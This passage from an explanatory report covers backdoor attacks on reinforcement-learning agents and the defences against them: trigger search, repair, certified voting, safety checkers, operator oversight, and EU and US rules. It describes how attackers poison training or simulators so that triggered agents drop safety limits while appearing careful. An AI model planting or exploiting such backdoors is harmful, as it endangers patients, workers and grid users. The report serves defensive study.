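| Network, rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

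The advantage was largest for the stealthiest backdoors. The search also found no triggers in clean agents. On average, it took 46 simulated steps to find a trigger for the humanoid and 384 for the ant, while *PolicyCleanse* took 765 and 1,296.

The comparison may slightly underrate the older method, whose creators reported 80 percent detection for the humanoid with three times as many episodes. The ant task is probably not a demanding test, since random search did as well as *PolicyCleanse* on it.

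#### Recovery

Recovery was less consistent. With the trigger present, the backdoored humanoid won 34.7 percent of its contests. *PolicyCleanse* raised this to 39.7 percent and *Plan2Cleanse* to 53.3 percent. For the ant, *PolicyCleanse* did better, with 40.3 percent compared with 31.3 percent for *Plan2Cleanse*. In the mobile network, replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second even for the two stealthier groups, close to the 12.1 of a clean controller.

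Some of the humanoid's improvement probably came from the extra planning rather than from neutralising the trigger. A clean humanoid won only 47.0 percent of its contests, and simulating the next few steps before moving gives an agent an advantage whether or not it has a backdoor. Testing the clean humanoid with the same planner would have shown how much of the improvement came from planning.

In the Atari games, the trigger was a patch on the screen. The program divided the picture into 49 squares and searched for one whose removal changed the agent's action. The next table compares the results with those of other defences. Pong ended after one point, so its score ranges from −1 to 1.

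| Defence | Pong, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.5 | 22.9 |
| Bharti and colleagues' filter | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| *BIRD* | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Neural Cleanse, designed for classifiers | −0.04 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 8.2 |

The filter performed slightly better than planning when the trigger was present, but it needed 12,000 steps of clean play. Planning needed no clean data and did not lower performance in normal play. The filter and *BIRD* each have identical results with and without the trigger, including the reported variation, so either both defences cancelled the trigger perfectly or the table reuses the same runs.

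Larger patches were harder to counter. In Pong, the score with *Plan2Cleanse* fell from 0.99 for a patch three pixels wide to 0.75 for one five pixels wide.

#### What the planning costs

Each corrected action required about 2,000 simulated steps for the humanoid and the ant, 1,000 in Pong, 600 in Breakout and 50 in the mobile network. Correcting an action in the mobile network took 26 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card, well within the time a network controller has to respond. At the same speed, 2,000 steps would take about a second, which is too slow for a warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second. Such a robot would need a faster simulator or a shorter search.

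The search can also miss a rare trigger, as *Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges. It finds only behaviour that lowers the reward or breaks a rule the defender has written down, so it might miss a backdoor that makes a delivery robot photograph a locked door as it passes.

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) and *PolicyGuard* (2026) are newer defences that also work while the agent runs. Newer attacks, including some that plant the backdoor after training, have defeated some existing defences.

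### Can retraining remove a backdoor?

An owner who finds a backdoor would usually prefer to remove it than to guard against it forever. TrojAI measured success at this with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × P₁/P₀

A is the attack success rate and P is normal performance, each measured before (0) and after (1) the repair. If a repair cuts attack success from 100 to 10 percent and normal accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A repair that removes the backdoor but reduces normal performance to zero has a fidelity of zero.

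Reese and colleagues give fidelity scores for image classifiers and language models, but not for agents. On image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. The best method's score is given as 0.94 in one passage of the report and 0.97 in another. This method used a second network, trained on 288 example classifiers, half of them poisoned, to correct the classifier's internal signals. The best score for language models was 0.52.

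SEAM, another TrojAI method, trains a network on randomly labelled examples until it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor, then restores the skill with a small set of correct examples. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the published tests were on images and text. An agent trained to walk might need far more examples to relearn that skill.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the agent's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain that nothing is left. For example, some backdoors in vision-language-action models survived fine-tuning on clean data almost intact.

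Published repairs may also be hard to reproduce. The *Plan2Cleanse* team could not match the reported results of SHINE, a 2024 method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, despite using its official code and exchanging several emails with its first author.

### Guarantees for poisoned records

A developer who trains an agent offline, on a stored dataset, can try to limit in advance what poisoning could achieve. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for certifying how many poisoned trajectories such an agent can tolerate. A trajectory is one complete recorded run, such as a patient's stay in hospital, and the certificate assumes the attacker may change it in any way. It can cover either the agent's action in a particular state or the total reward the agent will collect.

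Voting is one way to obtain such a guarantee. Suppose a developer divides the training trajectories into 100 groups, trains a policy on each group and lets the policies vote on every action. When the robot approaches a pallet, 70 policies vote to brake and 30 to accelerate. Each trajectory belongs to only one group, so altering it can change at most one vote. An attacker who altered 19 trajectories could at worst narrow the vote to 51 against 49, and the robot would still brake, but altering 20 could force a tie.

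This guarantee holds whatever the trigger looks like, and even if the defender has no clean data, as long as the number of altered trajectories stays small. Attacks such as *BAFFLE* and *CS-GBA* alter 5 to 10 percent of individual records. If a dataset has 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each and the attacker alters 5 percent of the steps at random, practically every trajectory will contain altered steps, so a guarantee limited to 19 altered trajectories would not apply.

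The vote also limits each policy to a hundredth of the data. That may be acceptable for a robot with millions of recorded steps, but a hospital with a few thousand patients would train each policy on only a few dozen.

### When the simulator itself is poisoned

Most of the other defences rely on observations that the defender knows to be clean. If the training simulator is malicious, as in the Daze attack, the defender may have none. The simulator's developer can put the trigger into the supposedly clean runs too, and every defence that learns from those runs will treat the trigger as normal.

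In their experiments, Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with a variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰. If a trigger changes one otherwise constant reading from 0 to 1 in 1 percent of the samples, the variance of that reading is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. This is a hundred million times the cut-off, so the filter would keep the trigger. An activation monitor would have a similar problem, because its record of normal activity would include the agent's response to the trigger.

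Planning also fails if the simulator misreports the consequences of an action. A defender might place various objects in the simulated aisle to see whether any makes the robot crash. A malicious simulator could detect the trigger object and ignore the command to accelerate, so the robot would appear safe.

One remedy is to collect data somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Bharti and colleagues suggest that the owner of a self-driving car could drive it for a few days in an enclosed facility. For a warehouse robot, this might mean a weekend in an empty building. But real camera images differ from simulated ones, and a detector will flag some of these differences as abnormal. A few days may also be too short to cover the rare situations the robot has to handle.

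### Preventing the poisoning

Since repair is uncertain, it makes sense to protect the training process. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on model origins, input filters and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. They also consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

A record of origin lists each dataset, model and software package, with its supplier, version and cryptographic fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight changes the code. Checking it would expose a pretrained policy that someone had altered and uploaded under a similar name, or a dataset whose files had changed since publication. The check would not help if the supplier was dishonest, as with the XZ Utils maintainer, whose own releases contained malicious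 code.

Isolated training means using a machine with no outside connection and few people who can log in. This hinders an intruder who has to read and alter the agent's episodes during training, but it doesn't stop malicious code that the developers install themselves. Neither Daze nor the altered rollout buffer in TrojanentRL needs to contact its author once installed.

In principle, code inspection covers that gap. According to Reese and colleagues, checking a delivered model's structure against the published design is fairly straightforward, which is why TrojAI concentrated on backdoors hidden in the weights. Checking the training software takes more work. A developer could store known rewards in a rollout buffer and confirm that they come back unchanged, but TrojanentRL's buffer would pass this test unless the observations contained the trigger. Comparing the code line by line with a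 trusted copy would be more reliable.

To check a simulator, a developer could replay the same commands in a second simulator from an unrelated supplier and look for steps where only one of the simulated robots moved. Simulators normally differ slightly, but a robot that does not respond to a command to accelerate at full speed should stand out.

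## What limits the damage if a poisoned agent is deployed?

The most dependable limits are ones the agent did not learn, such as a cap on a robot's speed, a maximum dose set in a drug pump or a relay that disconnects an overloaded power line. They work the same way whether or not the agent has a backdoor. But they stop only the harms that someone anticipated, and an agent can still do damage while staying within them. Limits that the agent learns give much weaker protection, because an attacker can poison them too.

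### Agents trained to obey a safety limit

Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a second number besides the reward, called the cost, which measures danger. A warehouse robot might incur a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to a person. Training then looks for a policy that solves

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

V_r is the expected return, V_c is the expected total cost, and κ is a limit that the developer sets. A common method turns the limit into a price λ for each unit of cost:

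maximise V_r(π) − λ[V_c(π) − κ]

Training raises λ while the agent exceeds the cost limit κ. Suppose κ is 1 and a robot can take either of two aisles. The short aisle has a return of 10 and a cost of 3, and the long one has a return of 7 and no cost. With λ at 0.5, the short aisle is worth 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9 and the long one 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5, so the robot takes the short aisle and exceeds the limit. When λ has risen to 2, the short aisle is worth 6 and the long one 9, so the robot takes the long one.

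Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, planted backdoors in agents of this kind. Their attacker supplies the finished policy, either as a contractor who does the training or by uploading a model for others to download. The attacker first trains a safe policy, which obeys the limit, and a reckless one, which only maximises reward. The victim's policy then learns from both by minimising

w × J(π(s), action to copy) − (1 − w) × J(π(s), action to avoid)

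J measures how far the policy's action is from the given one, and w sets the balance. The policy copies the safe action and avoids the reckless one in ordinary states, but does the reverse when the trigger is present.

The test tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator that TrojAI used for its wheeled vehicle. A robot had to reach a goal among eight hazards and five vases, with a cost limit of 25. The vases were normally placed at random, and arranging all five in a cross triggered the backdoor. An attacker could therefore do this by moving objects, without tampering with the robot's sensors.

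The table shows averages over 100 runs for one of the three safe training methods, with the trigger present in roughly one training run in ten. The last column shows results for a robot trained by the same method without the backdoor.

| Robot | Reward, no trigger | Cost, no trigger | Reward, trigger | Cost, trigger | Clean robot's cost, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point (a simple mobile robot) | 15.9 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 45.9 | 26.3 |
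| Car | 18.0 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 25.1 | 19.7 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 22.0 |

The trigger raised the reward as well as the cost, because the reckless policy takes shortcuts through the hazards. An owner who monitored only task performance would see an improvement. The trigger barely changed the clean robots' costs, so the backdoor caused most of the increase in the poisoned robots' costs.

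Guo and colleagues use a lenient definition of success. An attack counts as effective if the trigger raises the average cost to more than 25, and as stealthy if the cost without the trigger is at most 25 and the trigger does not lower the reward. The attack met both criteria in 40 of 45 combinations of robot, training method and trigger frequency. In one of those 40, the average cost rose only from 24.99 to 25.78, while the spread between runs was about 30. All five failures came when the trigger appeared in only about one in 20 or 25 training runs.

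The results also show a weakness of cost limits unrelated to attacks. The limit applies to the average cost, so individual runs can exceed it. For the Point robot without the trigger, the average cost was 22.6 with a spread of 25, so some runs must have gone well over the limit.

### Safety rules written in logic

A year earlier, Jiang, Liu and Kong, in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, had attacked agents that learn from rules in signal temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about a whole run, such as "always stay away from hazards". For a navigation task, they write the rule as

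φ = F(d_goal < r_goal) ∧ G(d_hazard > r_hazard)

F means "at some point during the run", G means "always", and ∧ means "and". The distance to the goal must at some point fall below r_goal, and the distance to the nearest hazard must always stay above r_hazard.

A formula converts each part of the rule into a score that is negative if the agent broke that part. For the hazard part, the score is the smallest margin during the run. If a robot has to stay at least 0.5 metres from the shelves and its distances were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 metres, the score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The agent's reward comes from the combined score for the whole rule, so developers don't have to set penalties by hand.

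The attacker reverses the rule in triggered states, so that the agent earns more for missing the goal and reaching a hazard. The attacker also subtracts a penalty when the agent enters a triggered state and pays a bonus of the same size if it then violates the safety rule. The penalty makes the agent keep its distance from triggered states, so it appears careful. Jiang and colleagues derive a minimum size for this amount:

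penalty > −γΛ / (1 − γ)

Λ, the lowest score in any triggered state, is negative. With γ at 0.99 and Λ at −0.5, the penalty must be more than 49.5, and they used 50.

The experiments used two kinds of trigger on four simulated tasks. The "active" trigger is a false reading from an acceleration sensor. The "passive" trigger is coming within 0.3 units of a hazard, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after deployment. In one case, with 2 percent of training steps poisoned, an agent with a passive backdoor broke its safety rule in 60 percent of test runs. Attacks that also overrode the agent's actions during training worked best, because otherwise the agent had to discover the harmful actions for itself.

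The evidence that passive backdoors are stealthy is weak. Jiang and colleagues measured normal behaviour only outside the triggered states, which here means away from hazards. An owner who tested the robot close to obstacles would probably see it crash.

In both studies, the safety limit applies only during training. The costs and rules shape the policy's weights, but the deployed policy contains nothing that adds up costs or compares distances with a limit. An attacker who can alter rewards can often alter costs too, and Guo and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to alter either. Training logs that show costs below the limit are therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave when a trigger appears.

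### Limits outside the learned policy

A separate checker can examine each command before it reaches the motors. It works best with a simple backup controller, such as a program that brakes in a straight line. The checker lets the agent's action a through only if the backup could still prevent an accident afterwards:

- command = a, if the backup controller can still keep the robot safe after a
- command = the backup controller's action, otherwise

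Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and can speed up or slow down by 2 metres per second each second. If it accelerates for a tenth of a second, it covers 0.21 metres and reaches 2.2 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 2.2² / (2 × 2) = 1.21 metres. The checker should therefore block the command to accelerate if the pallet is less than 1.42 metres away. This check works even if nobody has identified the trigger or discovered the backdoor.

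Collision avoidance needs accurate readings, so an attacker who falsified the robot's laser scan could defeat it. Correct readings don't guarantee safety either, since the TurtleBot3 with the printed floor patch hit an obstacle even though its collision avoidance was switched on.

The checker must also be independent of the agent. A backdoored agent that adjusts voltage-protection thresholds, like the one described earlier, could loosen the limit meant to contain the damage.

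Nine agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for operators of critical infrastructure. "Operational technology" means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance recommends setting thresholds at which a plant switches from AI back to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends planning in advance how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

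The right backup depends on the job. A warehouse robot can usually just stop, but a ventilator or a microgrid controller can't, so its backup has to keep doing the work in a simpler way. An attacker could still bring a warehouse to a standstill by showing the trigger repeatedly, although that is much better than a series of collisions.

Most equipment also has simpler limits that don't rely on prediction. A drug pump can block any dose above a set maximum. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and disconnects the line if the current stays too high for too long.

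| Limit | What it stops | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Robot speed and force limits | Violent collisions | Slow collisions, dropped loads, deliveries to the wrong place |
| Checker with a backup controller | Actions that lead to states listed as unsafe | Harm that nobody described to the checker |
| Maximum dose | A single overdose | Repeated doses that add up, or treatment that the patient needs but doesn't get |
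| Protective relay | Damage to an overloaded line | The loss of supply after the line disconnects |

A relay can protect a power line without preventing harm elsewhere on the grid. If a poisoned agent sends too much power through one line, the relay saves the line by disconnecting it. The power then flows through other lines and may overload them.

### A harmful series of permitted doses

Suppose an agent sets a drug dose every four hours, and the pump delivers at most 10 milligrams at a time. The patient's body clears 20 percent of the drug between doses, and more than 35 milligrams in the body is dangerous. (The drug and its numbers are invented.) If the backdoored agent orders 60 milligrams, the pump delivers only 10, which does no harm.

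But the agent could order the maximum every time. The amount in the body after dose n would be

Aₙ = 0.8 × Aₙ₋₁ + 10

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours since the first dose | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Milligrams in the body | 10.0 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 36.9 |

The sixth dose takes the patient past the danger level, although each dose is within the pump's limit. If the agent continued, the amount would approach 50 milligrams. The trigger would have to be present for all six decisions, which is easy to arrange if it is in a part of the patient's record that rarely changes.

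A second limit of 30 milligrams in any 24 hours would solve the problem for this patient, because the amount in the body would stay below 34 milligrams no matter how the agent timed the doses. But a patient with failing kidneys might clear only 10 percent between doses, and the same two limits would then allow almost 58 milligrams. A limiter that estimated how much of the drug was in each patient's body would do better, though it would be more complicated and would depend on patient data, which an attacker might be able to alter.

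### What can a human operator notice?

An operator is a weak safeguard against a fast machine. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and a person needs one second to react, the robot will have made ten decisions before the person can press the stop button. CISA and its partners also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved in the decisions.

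A control-room engineer may have more time. The grid agents in *RL2Grid* act every five minutes, and an engineer would see an overloaded line or a falling voltage on the usual displays. A poisoned forecast is harder to notice because its effects appear the next day and resemble those of an ordinary bad forecast. The time available for each decision also depends on how many there are. If one person had to decide on all of the California grid operator's 500 or more nightly outage requests in an eight-hour shift, they would have less than a minute for each.

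A clinician who reviews one steroid recommendation a day has plenty of time, but may not recognise a poisoned one. Clinicians may often disagree with clean recommendations too. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is poisoned, and a clinician rejects every poisoned one and 25 percent of the rest. Only about one rejection in 250 would then involve a poisoned recommendation, so the clinician would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. The review would still protect the patient, because the clinician can reject a bad recommendation without knowing what caused it.

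That protection depends on the clinician still reviewing each recommendation properly. People tend to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call "automation bias". According to the joint guidance, operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety problems that the AI misses, and can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Frequent false alarms add to the danger by distracting operators.

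A backdoor could make over-reliance worse, because months of good performance before the trigger appears may persuade people to stop checking. This is an inference, and the guidance does not measure any of these effects. The backdoor experiments in earlier sections did not test whether an operator would have stepped in, so they do not show how much human review would reduce the harm.

The agencies recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against independent evidence, such as a separate temperature or voltage reading, or what they can see and hear. They also advise operators to log the AI's decisions under its own identity, so investigators can tell them apart from staff decisions.

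### What do the rules require?

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US and international guidance explicitly requires anyone to test an agent for backdoors. The AI Act contains a binding duty to address data poisoning, but that duty does not apply yet.

| Document | Legal status in December 2026 | What it asks for on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but applies to high-risk systems only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures against poisoned data and models "where appropriate" |
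| US FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Attention to data poisoning as part of a device's cybersecurity |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Final, voluntary | Data poisoning as one of the threats to plan for |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain sensitive uses and AI used as a safety component of regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. The article doesn't mention triggers or any particular test, though a regulator could read "detect" as calling for backdoor tests in some cases. It also says that backup or fail-safe plans may be part of making a system robust.

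The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. This suggests that limits outside the learned policy could count towards compliance.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, sets different dates for different fields:

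- **Power grids.** The Act's list of sensitive uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, for which the rules apply from 2 December 2027.
- **Medical devices.** The high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028, as the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.
- **Robots.** The regulation moves machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

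Some of the systems described earlier may fall outside these rules. AI that only optimises performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A solar forecaster like the one GridTroj attacked, whose errors mainly cost money, might therefore be exempt, while an agent that disconnects power lines probably would not be. The Act generally covers systems already on the market when the rules start to apply only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

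The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model or tool to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so a company could demand information about a simulator it pays for, but not about a free rollout buffer maintained by volunteers.

It is still unclear what measures will count as appropriate. Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards can presume that they comply, but standards bodies have missed two deadlines for writing them. They had published only one, on quality management, when the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) was updated in October 2026. Certain products can instead satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

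#### US medical devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists data poisoning among the AI-specific threats that device makers should address when they apply to the FDA. The draft states that it is nonbinding and not for implementation. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, still described it as a draft on October 22, 2026. An FDA agenda places the final version on the agency's "B-list" of planned guidance.

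Finalising the guidance would not make it law. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes another FDA document, which says that "guidance documents do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Companies still have a reason to prepare, because they need the FDA's permission to sell many devices. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in FDA questions about topics such as data poisoning, even for devices that don't connect to the internet. A company could answer those questions by describing where its data came from and who could edit it, without looking for a trigger.

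#### Operational technology

Voluntary joint guidance from CISA and its partners advises operators to include data poisoning in their threat models and to hire or assign people to test their AI systems by attacking them. It also recommends asking suppliers for a list of software components and for the ability to switch AI features off.

According to the guidance, operators should first test AI on equipment that is not in service and move it to live equipment only if it does well. This testing would catch many ordinary faults, but would probably miss a backdoor unless the testers searched for one.
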